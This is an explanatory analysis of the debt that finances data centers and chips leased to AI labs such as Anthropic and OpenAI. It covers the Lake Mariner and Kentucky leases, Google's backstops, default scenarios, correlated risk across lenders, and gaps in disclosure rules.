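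Cost overruns could be more expensive. At TeraWulf's 2025 estimate of $8 million to $10 million per megawatt, Lake Mariner's 378 megawatts would cost $3.0 billion to $3.8 billion. A 20 percent overrun on the midpoint would be $680 million. TeraWulf has committed to fund completion, but its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was only $76.2 million (Griffin 2026, *What TeraWulf (WULF) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call*), so it would have to raise most of the money from investors. In April it sold $1.04 billion of shares at $19 each. By early November the price was $11.70, so raising the same sum would take over 60 percent more shares.

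The lenders lose nothing as long as TeraWulf finds the money. If it does not, they have a claim on an unfinished site, and Google owes nothing on any lease that has not begun. TeraWulf warned investors in 2025 that tenants could end their leases after significant construction delays, so Fluidstack might also leave. If the site then sold for $1.5 billion, the lenders would lose $1.7 billion of the $3.2 billion they lent.

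Google agreed to pledge its first TeraWulf warrants to the construction lenders until its support begins. At $11.70 a share, the 41 million shares are worth about $480 million. The lenders would need this collateral if TeraWulf ran out of money, but the shares would then be worth far less.

Lenders still bore much of this risk in September, almost a year after the bond sale. TeraWulf's revenue from computing leases was $63 million in the third quarter. Fluidstack's full rent at Lake Mariner would be about $168 million a quarter, so most of that rent had not started or had started only late in the quarter.

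金融界's *Cipher Mining(CIFR.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a Chinese report on Cipher's earnings call, describes rising construction costs across the industry. Tyler Page, Cipher's chief executive, said the company now settles a building's design before it signs a lease. Cipher raised $850 million from convertible notes as it extended the Barber Lake lease from 10 to 20 years. The longer lease gives that site's lenders more time to recover their money from rent. NewsBTC's *Cipher Digital Starts Booking HPC Lease Revenue as $9.1B Contract Takes Shape* (2026) reports that Cipher recorded its first computing lease revenue in the third quarter.

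Politics can cause delays too. The governor-elect of Texas has pledged a moratorium on data centers, according to *TeraWulf Falls 4% Despite Google Backstop for $19 Billion Anthropic Leases* (Moadel, 2026). Whether the moratorium would affect Abernathy depends on how it treats sites already under construction.

### If Fluidstack defaults

If Fluidstack failed in 2029, when Lake Mariner should be finished and full of chips, Google would have to take over the leases. TeraWulf and its lenders would probably lose little, beyond waiting a month or two for the rent. Google would owe about $670 million a year, but it could use the space or rent it to someone else.

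Anthropic could lose the data center even if it had paid Fluidstack on time. If Google takes over the lease, it has to offer access to Fluidstack's largest customers, those needing at least 200 megawatts, for up to 12 months on commercially reasonable terms. After that, Google can keep the space for its own work. Google can also choose to take over a lease when TeraWulf plans to end it because of a breach other than missed rent.

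The losses would be larger if Fluidstack failed in 2033 and Google paid the fee. TeraWulf would lose its tenant and about three remaining years of the lease, worth roughly $1.7 billion after operating costs. It would also give Google part of the project company, and it could not pursue Fluidstack for the lost rent because Google's payment releases Fluidstack from the lease. The lenders would lose only the debt that the fee and the value of the building did not cover.

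### If Anthropic defaults while Fluidstack survives

Google's promise at Lake Mariner does not cover a default by Anthropic, because Fluidstack is the tenant. If Anthropic defaulted, Fluidstack would still owe the rent, and TeraWulf and its lenders would lose nothing as long as Fluidstack paid. Fluidstack would bear the loss until it found another customer.

Fluidstack might not be able to wait long, because it would owe about $2.7 billion a year if all five sites charged the same rent per megawatt as Lake Mariner. Once Fluidstack missed a payment at Lake Mariner, Google would have to choose among its three options there. A default by Anthropic could therefore affect Google after a delay.

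The chips might no longer be in the building by then. Broadcom, which supports the debt on Anthropic's leased racks, can arrange a sale of the racks if Anthropic defaults. If the buyer moved them elsewhere, the equipment left at Lake Mariner might not be able to draw even half of the agreed power. Google could then choose the capped fee even in the first six years. TeraWulf would lose its tenant, and the lenders would get a single payment that might not cover the debt. Google already uses this type of chip and might prefer to keep the racks where they are, but the lenders could not force it to.

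### The Kentucky leases

In July 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent a campus in Hawesville, Kentucky, directly from TeraWulf. The 20-year leases cover three buildings with 401 megawatts of capacity, and the rent should total about $19 billion. TeraWulf said then that a party with investment-grade credit was backing the agreement, according to Techzine's *TeraWulf signs AI mega-deal with Anthropic*. TeraWulf disclosed on November 4 that the backer was Google.

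| | Lake Mariner | Kentucky |
|---|---|---|
| Tenant | Fluidstack | Anthropic |
| First lease term | 10 years | 20 years |
| Debt | $3.2 billion | About $5 billion planned |
| Google's support begins | When each lease begins | When the last data hall under each lease opens |
| Google receives | Warrants for about 14% of TeraWulf | A fee |

Since Anthropic is the tenant, Google's support covers a default by Anthropic itself, but lenders have to wait longer for that support than at Lake Mariner. According to *Whoever Cosigns AI's Rent Will Own Its Slowdown* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's rent starts as each data hall opens, while Google's support under each lease starts only when the last hall opens. If nine of a building's ten halls were open, Anthropic would owe rent on nine, but Google's support would not yet cover any of that rent.

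The support may also end early, because it lasts only until Anthropic has held a strong investment-grade rating for three months, according to *TeraWulf Plans $5 Billion Bond Sale* (Faisal, 2026), which relays the Financial Times. TeraWulf expects that to happen in 2028, when the last halls should open, so Google's support might last only a few months or never begin. Blackstone has told investors that Anthropic may not get such a rating immediately after its IPO. A delay would extend Google's support.

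If Anthropic did get the rating in 2028, its lenders would rely on Anthropic alone for most of the 20 years. A good rating in 2028 would be only weak evidence that it could pay in 2040. Faisal does not say whether Google's support would return after a downgrade, so bond buyers should check the terms for this.

Google may also gain a right to the capacity. Brinsa reports that Google must remain committed to each lease for six years if the Google chips installed there could use at least half of Anthropic's reserved power. This resembles the Lake Mariner rule, under which Google must become the tenant. Brinsa argues that backing a lab's rent can give a company control of the lab's data centers. If Anthropic failed while computing was scarce, Google could get 401 megawatts of finished capacity, equipped for its own type of chip, for about $950 million a year in rent. In a general slump, Google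 could end up paying for space it did not need under the same terms.

TeraWulf plans to sell about $5 billion of high-yield bonds (rated below investment grade) and add about $1 billion of its own money. The News International's *AI data center developer TeraWulf announces high-yield debt sale* (2026) reported on December 4 that the sale should start within days. Patrick Fleury, TeraWulf's chief financial officer, said that it was too early to predict the price but that the company's first project bond yielded about 7 percent.

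Once the campus is finished, its rent should comfortably cover its debt payments. If operating costs take 15 percent of the rent, as TeraWulf first expected at Lake Mariner, about $808 million a year would remain. Repaying $5 billion over 20 years at 7 percent would cost $472 million a year, for a coverage ratio of 1.7.

Most of the risk comes before then. Interest at 7 percent would cost $350 million a year while little or no rent came in and Google owed nothing. Skibell (2026), in *Bitcoin miner bets on AI with $19B deal in Kentucky*, reports that some of the campus's neighbors have opposed it. TeraWulf has hired the engineering company Fluor to build all three buildings. A construction contract can make the contractor pay for some overruns, but only if the price is largely fixed.

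TeraWulf has taken risks on the site from the start. In March, four months before Anthropic signed, it arranged a $500 million, 364-day construction loan, according to a filing reproduced by Boardroom Alpha. Moadel puts the development cost at $4 billion to $4.5 billion. A 20 percent overrun at the top of that range would add $900 million, nearly as much as TeraWulf raised from its April share sale, and any late bills at Lake Mariner would draw on the same money.

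## How trouble at one lab could reach many lenders at once

Seven borrowers have arranged about $113 billion of debt for Anthropic's leased chips and the buildings that will house them. They are the special purpose vehicles in the June and October chip financings and the five projects that will rent to Fluidstack. TeraWulf's Kentucky campus will soon be the eighth borrower. A lender who spread money evenly among the first seven would have different collateral, builders and backers, but every loan would depend on Anthropic's payments.

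### Ten loans with one customer

Suppose a lender makes ten equal loans, each with a 10 percent chance of default. If the defaults are unrelated, the chance that all ten loans default is 0.1 to the tenth power, or one in ten billion. If all ten borrowers depend on one customer and default only when it fails, the chance is one in ten. The table also includes a case in which five loans depend on one lab and five on another, and the labs fail independently of each other.

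| | Ten unrelated customers | Two customers | One customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of defaults | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that no loan defaults | 35% | 81% | 90% |
| Chance that at least four default | 1.3% | 19% | 10% |
| Chance that all ten default | One in ten billion | 1% | 10% |

The expected loss is the same in all three cases, but the risk to investors who buy a senior tranche backed by all ten loans is very different. If junior investors absorb the first three defaults, senior investors lose money 1.3 percent of the time when the customers are unrelated, and 10 to 19 percent of the time when there are only one or two customers. Van Nieuwerburgh's March draft cites research by Coval, Jurek and Stafford on how structured finance can hide rare but severe losses, and amplify them when its assumptions fail.

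OpenAI and Anthropic are linked, but trouble at one could help the other as well as hurt it. If OpenAI failed because its customers had moved to Anthropic, Anthropic's lenders would be safer. Customers can move quickly. In PREA Quarterly's *Data center financing* (2026), Advait Arun of the Center for Public Enterprise describes users flocking to Google's Gemini 3 and then, by spring, to Anthropic's Claude Code.

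A general fall in demand for paid AI would hurt both labs, and so would a good free alternative. Stefan Hepp notes in his Chicago Booth article that in July a Chinese laboratory released a free model that came close to the leading American systems. The chance that both labs fail together is therefore probably higher than the table's 1 percent.

### The labs' share of the cloud companies' orders

The two labs account for about 89 percent of all signed contracts for AI computing, according to AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026). OpenAI has $730.4 billion of the total and Anthropic $671.5 billion. Microsoft, the next largest buyer, has $70.9 billion. These are face values, which count some contracts at their upper limits, so the labs may end up buying less.

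The table combines that count with the minimum payments in Anthropic's filing, which *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists by supplier. The figure for OpenAI's orders from Amazon is Amazon's $248 billion minus Anthropic's minimum, and the Google figure covers only Anthropic.

| Supplier | OpenAI | Anthropic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | $300 billion | – | $300 billion |
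| Microsoft | $250 billion | $45 billion | $295 billion |
| Amazon | $138 billion | $110 billion | $248 billion |
| Google | – | $121 billion | $121 billion |

Microsoft's backlog rose 73 percent in a year to $677 billion, according to Scott's *Microsoft's (NASDAQ: MSFT) $677 Billion Backlog Signals AI Ambition* (2026). The labs' orders, at their original value, equal 44 percent of that backlog, close to OpenAI's 45 percent share of Oracle's. The true share is lower because OpenAI has already used some of the $250 billion commitment it signed in October 2025. If it has used $30 billion, the labs' share is 39 percent.

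Microsoft depends much less on OpenAI for its current income. OpenAI paid Microsoft $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or 11 percent of Microsoft's total revenue of $92.3 billion, according to dasTECHNO's *Microsoft Quartalszahlen* (2026). But that payment equals everything OpenAI earned from its own customers in the same three months.

Anthropic's minimum payments are firmer than most orders because it owes them whether or not it uses the computing. But Sean notes that Anthropic pays only as suppliers deliver the capacity, and AIStockWire adds that it can end the contracts if a supplier commits a serious breach and does not fix it. A supplier that opens its sites late could therefore lose income even if its customer can pay.

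### Suppliers that invest in their customers

Some suppliers have also invested in their customers. Broadcom, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia bought Anthropic shares in November, and Nvidia owns part of CoreWeave.

A chip company adds to the risk when it finances a lab that buys its chips. Suppose it invests $10 billion in a lab, which spends it all on the company's chips. The chips cost $6 billion to make, so the company reports a $4 billion profit and owns a stake worth $10 billion. If the lab then fails, the stake is worthless and the company is $6 billion worse off than if it had never made the deal. It also loses its future sales to the lab. If it had also guaranteed $10 billion of the lab's debt, and a sale of the chips repaid only half of that, it would lose another $5 billion.

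Arun calls these ties "risk mutualism" because each firm takes risks based on another's expected growth. He considers them a warning sign but not yet a serious one, since suppliers in many industries help their customers pay. He also worries that AI companies lack the cash to back their commitments. That is now less true of Anthropic, but its $240 billion would cover only about a quarter of the $900.9 billion it has promised.

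### How the trouble would spread

News about one lab has already coincided with falls in several companies' share prices. On October 8 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's run rate was about $20 billion lower than investors had thought. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that during that day's trading, CoreWeave's shares fell 8 percent, Oracle's 6 percent, AMD's and Broadcom's 5 percent and Nvidia's 3 percent. The timing does not prove that the report caused the falls, and shares can lose a lot of value without any loan going unpaid. Losses would reach lenders through other channels, most of which are slower.

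If OpenAI missed its payments, CoreWeave, Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon would all lose income in the same month, but their creditors would be affected at different times. The CoreWeave subsidiary that serves OpenAI would have cash for less than six weeks of debt payments, while Oracle could pay its landlords from its other business for much longer.

Lenders would also call on several backstops at once. If Anthropic defaulted, Broadcom could owe up to $72.5 billion on the two chip financings, just as it lost one of its largest customers. Broadcom's deals all draw on the same cash flow, so a lender in one needs to know about the others. Google could easily afford its backstop of Fluidstack's obligations at three sites, which totals at least $5.9 billion.

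Downgrades can spread trouble before anyone misses a payment. S&P's negative outlook applies to Meta, Hyperion and the El Paso campus, which Schmedders sums up as "Different deals, same customer." Oracle, which S&P rates one notch above junk, is a more worrying case. An Oracle downgrade caused by OpenAI could also affect the debt of leased sites that OpenAI does not use. Investors allowed to hold only investment-grade debt might then have to sell many of these bonds at once.

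Lenders with no other connection to each other are all exposed to chip prices. The June and October financings will pay for up to $97.5 billion of equipment for Anthropic. If Anthropic failed and the equipment sold for 40 percent of its cost, buyers would have to spend up to $39 billion. Hyperscalers may invest more than $800 billion this year, so they could buy the equipment in a strong market. In a slump they would cut their own orders, and few other firms are set up to use Google's type of chip.

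A fall in chip prices would also affect borrowers whose customers were still paying. Hepp explains that lenders respond by revaluing their collateral and lending a smaller share of its value. If a cloud company buys $1 billion of chips and its lenders reduce that share from 75 to 60 percent, the company has to put in another $150 million of its own. CoreWeave would struggle to do this often, since it has ruled out new unsecured borrowing at current rates.

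Hyperscalers could pass a slump in demand on to landlords by moving work from rented data centers into their own. If a hyperscaler owns 10 gigawatts, rents 5 and needs 20 percent less computing, it can give up 3 gigawatts. If all of that is rented, its landlords lose 60 percent of their business with it while its own sites stay full. Long leases would slow this down, but it could eventually hurt landlords and lenders that never dealt with OpenAI or Anthropic.

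Schmedders argues that lenders could stop making new loans even without a default, because a large customer that cut its spending plans could reduce the value of several investments at once and make lenders more cautious. Unfinished projects would be the most exposed. If a bank refuses to lend the second half of a $1 billion construction budget, it protects $500 million of its own money, but whoever lent the first half has a claim on a building that cannot earn rent.

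The way banks fund these projects could make such a retreat more sudden. Van Nieuwerburgh cites early evidence from Gete and Mercader that some data center lenders make loans to sell them. A lender that plans to sell a loan has less reason to check the borrower carefully and cannot keep lending once investors stop buying. The $18 billion loan for Oracle's Jupiter site, which traded at about 90 cents on the dollar, may be an early case of buyers holding back.

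Some newer loans avoid part of this problem. Arun describes a planned deal in which one long loan covers both the data center's construction and its working life. The hyperscaler pays for cost overruns and starts paying rent even if the site has no power connection yet. Arun worries less about refinancing than he did in 2025, but mainly for projects with the strongest tenants. A lab's landlord is less likely to get such terms.

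### Who holds the debt

Published totals for AI debt range from about $200 billion to $1.4 trillion, largely because they count different things.

| Source of the count | Total | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Van Nieuwerburgh, October 2026 | About $1.4 trillion | Debt issued through structures like Hyperion's |
| PREA Quarterly, for October 2025 | $1.2 trillion | Investment-grade debt tied to AI |
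| Hepp, 2026 | About $1.07 trillion | Hyperscalers' own bonds, project debt, private credit, securitized debt and chip loans |
| Moody's, 2026 | $970 billion | Hyperscalers' lease commitments, $660 billion of them off balance sheet |
| S&P, 2026 | About $675 billion | Hyperscaler leases that have not yet begun |
| Aldasoro and colleagues, January 2026 | More than $200 billion | Private credit loans to companies in AI, big data and cloud computing |

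Adding the lease totals to the debt totals would often count the same money twice, because a landlord uses rent to repay its loans. The Moody's and S&P figures, neither of which measures what the labs owe, also overlap because a lease that has not begun is usually off the tenant's balance sheet.

Even the debt counts are hard to reconcile, so outsiders know only very roughly how much debt sits outside the hyperscalers. Hepp's total includes $520 billion of ordinary bonds that hyperscalers sold in their own names. Without them, his total is about $545 billion: $250 billion of project and data center debt, $200 billion of private credit, $60 billion of infrastructure and asset-backed securities, and $35 billion of loans secured on chips and other assets. Van Nieuwerburgh's figure for debt outside the hyperscalers is more than two and a half times as large. He calls his count preliminary, and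 Hepp says his private credit figure is an estimate.

Van Nieuwerburgh attributes about half of his total to banks. Hepp agrees that banks are important lenders but finds that they mostly hold the safer claims. He expects private credit funds to take the first losses and pass them on to the pension plans and endowments that invest in them and to insurers owned by private equity firms.

Banks have little equity of their own, so it matters how much of the debt they hold. Xu reports Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate that debt funds about 90 percent of a traditional bank's assets and about 50 percent of a private credit fund's. If 2 percent of each one's assets became worthless, the bank would lose 20 percent of its equity and the fund would lose 4 percent. Banks also lend to private credit funds, so they can be exposed to a data center without having lent to it.

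Ordinary savers own some of this debt through funds. A Canadian pension manager, CDPQ, joined a $7.5 billion loan to CoreWeave, and in August a Fidelity mutual fund had 1.6 percent of its portfolio in CoreWeave bonds, according to Schmedders. Holdings can change quickly, and a list of the original buyers would already be out of date. By late October, PIMCO had sold about half of its Hyperion bonds and about half of the $10 billion in debt it had bought for an Oracle data center.

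### What central banks have said

In the most detailed official analysis, a January bulletin for the Bank for International Settlements, Aldasoro and colleagues judge that the risks to financial stability "appear moderate". AI-related companies account for almost 8 percent of private credit lending, and most funds have no loans to them. Most funds also lock in their investors' money for about four to eight years, so investors cannot all withdraw it in a panic.

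Some private credit funds may be more exposed to AI than the average fund. About a fifth of private credit funds lend to AI-related firms, and these loans make up 5 percent of the average fund's lending. If that average includes funds with no AI loans, AI loans make up about 25 percent of lending, on average, at the funds that have them.

The bulletin, which predates both of Anthropic's chip financings, also compares AI investment with earlier booms. That investment was about 1 percent of American GDP in mid-2025, similar to the shale oil boom and half the size of the rise in technology investment in the 1990s. Van Nieuwerburgh projects a much larger average of 3.63 percent, though he counts power infrastructure and many sites that developers have yet to build. According to the bulletin, growth slowed by more than one percentage point on average after earlier investment booms ended, so the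 economy could suffer even if banks did not.

Later warnings focused more on shared exposure. According to Schmedders, the European Central Bank said in November that AI debt was linking parts of the financial system. If confidence weakened, several kinds of investment could lose value at once. The Kansas City Fed's *Beyond Valuations* argues that the risks go beyond overpriced assets and may include lasting changes in the structure of finance.

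A more alarming article at interest.co.nz describes a possible repeat of 2007. Nonbank lenders would lose short-term funding because of doubts about credit, and would have to sell assets into a falling market. The Federal Reserve would come under pressure to support data center debt. This seems less likely than a slow decline, because private credit funds rely much less on short-term money than the lenders that failed in 2007 did. But some private credit vehicles are open to ordinary investors, who may pull out sooner than pension funds would.

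### Why the losses might stay small

Hepp's stress test supports the calmer view. He assumes a severe fall in confidence that cuts the value of AI-related shares by $10 trillion to $14 trillion, and calculates that lenders would lose $60 billion to $140 billion, or 6 to 13 percent of the debt he counts. Shareholders would bear most of the losses, because a landlord with a sound tenant can keep paying its lenders while share prices collapse. He thinks credit losses would emerge gradually, through delayed projects, private restructurings and refinancing difficulties.

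The largest suppliers could also survive the loss of a lab. Microsoft's quarterly revenue grew 19 percent over the past year, or by about $15 billion. Losing OpenAI's $10 billion would undo about two-thirds of that growth. Oracle and CoreWeave are much weaker, and Broadcom's promises are large even for a very profitable company, so some lenders are far better protected than others.

If a lab failed for its own reasons, other firms might take over its capacity. Anthropic spent $5 billion in the third quarter on expensive short-term rentals because it had ordered too little computing. If OpenAI failed while that shortage lasted, Anthropic would be an obvious new tenant. This would help little if overall demand for AI fell, because both labs would then want less space.

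Investors who understand the risk may also have received fair payment for it. The lenders who relied on Anthropic without Broadcom's support got 8.5 percent, and CoreWeave's bonds yielded 17.9 percent in November. But these rates reflect the chance that one borrower fails and may not reflect the chance that many fail together. Aldasoro and colleagues found that AI-related firms and other borrowers pay similar spreads, even after adjusting for loan terms and the borrowers' age and location. If AI loans are more likely to fail together than other loans, the spread on them is too low.

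### Whether disclosure would reveal the common customer

Van Nieuwerburgh wants regulators to record the owners, lenders, tenant and guarantors of each large project. For some of the financings in the earlier sections, the table shows whether such a record would name the lab behind each one.

| Financing | Who signs the lease | Lab it depends on | Named in the record? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle's Michigan campus | Oracle | OpenAI | No |
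| Buildings that CoreWeave rents | CoreWeave | OpenAI, among other customers | No |
| Lake Mariner | Fluidstack | Anthropic | No |
| June chip financing | Anthropic | Anthropic | Yes |
| Kentucky campus | Anthropic | Anthropic | Yes |

The record would identify the lab only when the lab signs the lease itself. Otherwise, a regulator would see Oracle, CoreWeave and Fluidstack as three unrelated tenants. The record would omit each tenant's main customers and the share of the tenant's income that each provides. Hepp comes closer to covering this by suggesting that investors first ask who ultimately supplies the cash flow. Van Nieuwerburgh's broader aim in March was to locate exposure "in economic rather than purely legal terms", so adding the end customer would fit his proposal well.

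Existing disclosure rules do not fill this gap. Cape Fear Advisors notes that the numerical thresholds for reporting a customer or a deal all depend on a single year or a single transaction. American companies must report when one customer brings in at least 10 percent of their annual revenue, but a contract that starts next year has not brought in any revenue yet. OpenAI can therefore make up nearly half of a supplier's future orders before it reaches the threshold. When CoreWeave, Oracle and the other shares fell on October 8, none of the seven companies Cape Fear Advisors checked mentioned OpenAI in a filing that day or the next.

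Less is publicly known about OpenAI's commitments than about Anthropic's. Most of OpenAI's contracts have no published cancellation terms, according to AIStockWire, while Anthropic had to describe its terms before it could sell shares to the public. If OpenAI goes public in 2027, lenders could learn more about their shared exposure from its filing than from a new accounting rule.

A bank can search its own loans for OpenAI's name, but it cannot see what other banks, insurers and private credit funds hold. Xu reports that Van Nieuwerburgh wants the Federal Reserve, the Treasury and other financial regulators to compile data on all these holdings. If the data included the end customer, regulators could estimate how much each type of lender would lose if OpenAI or Anthropic stopped paying.

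Better information could also make lenders pull back sooner. A fund that learned six of its ten loans depended on Anthropic might refuse a seventh, even for a sound project, and some developers would then fail to finish their sites. Van Nieuwerburgh says he wants the risk priced correctly, which would include charging higher interest rates on projects that share a customer. This correction would cost lenders less now than after they have financed several more years of construction.
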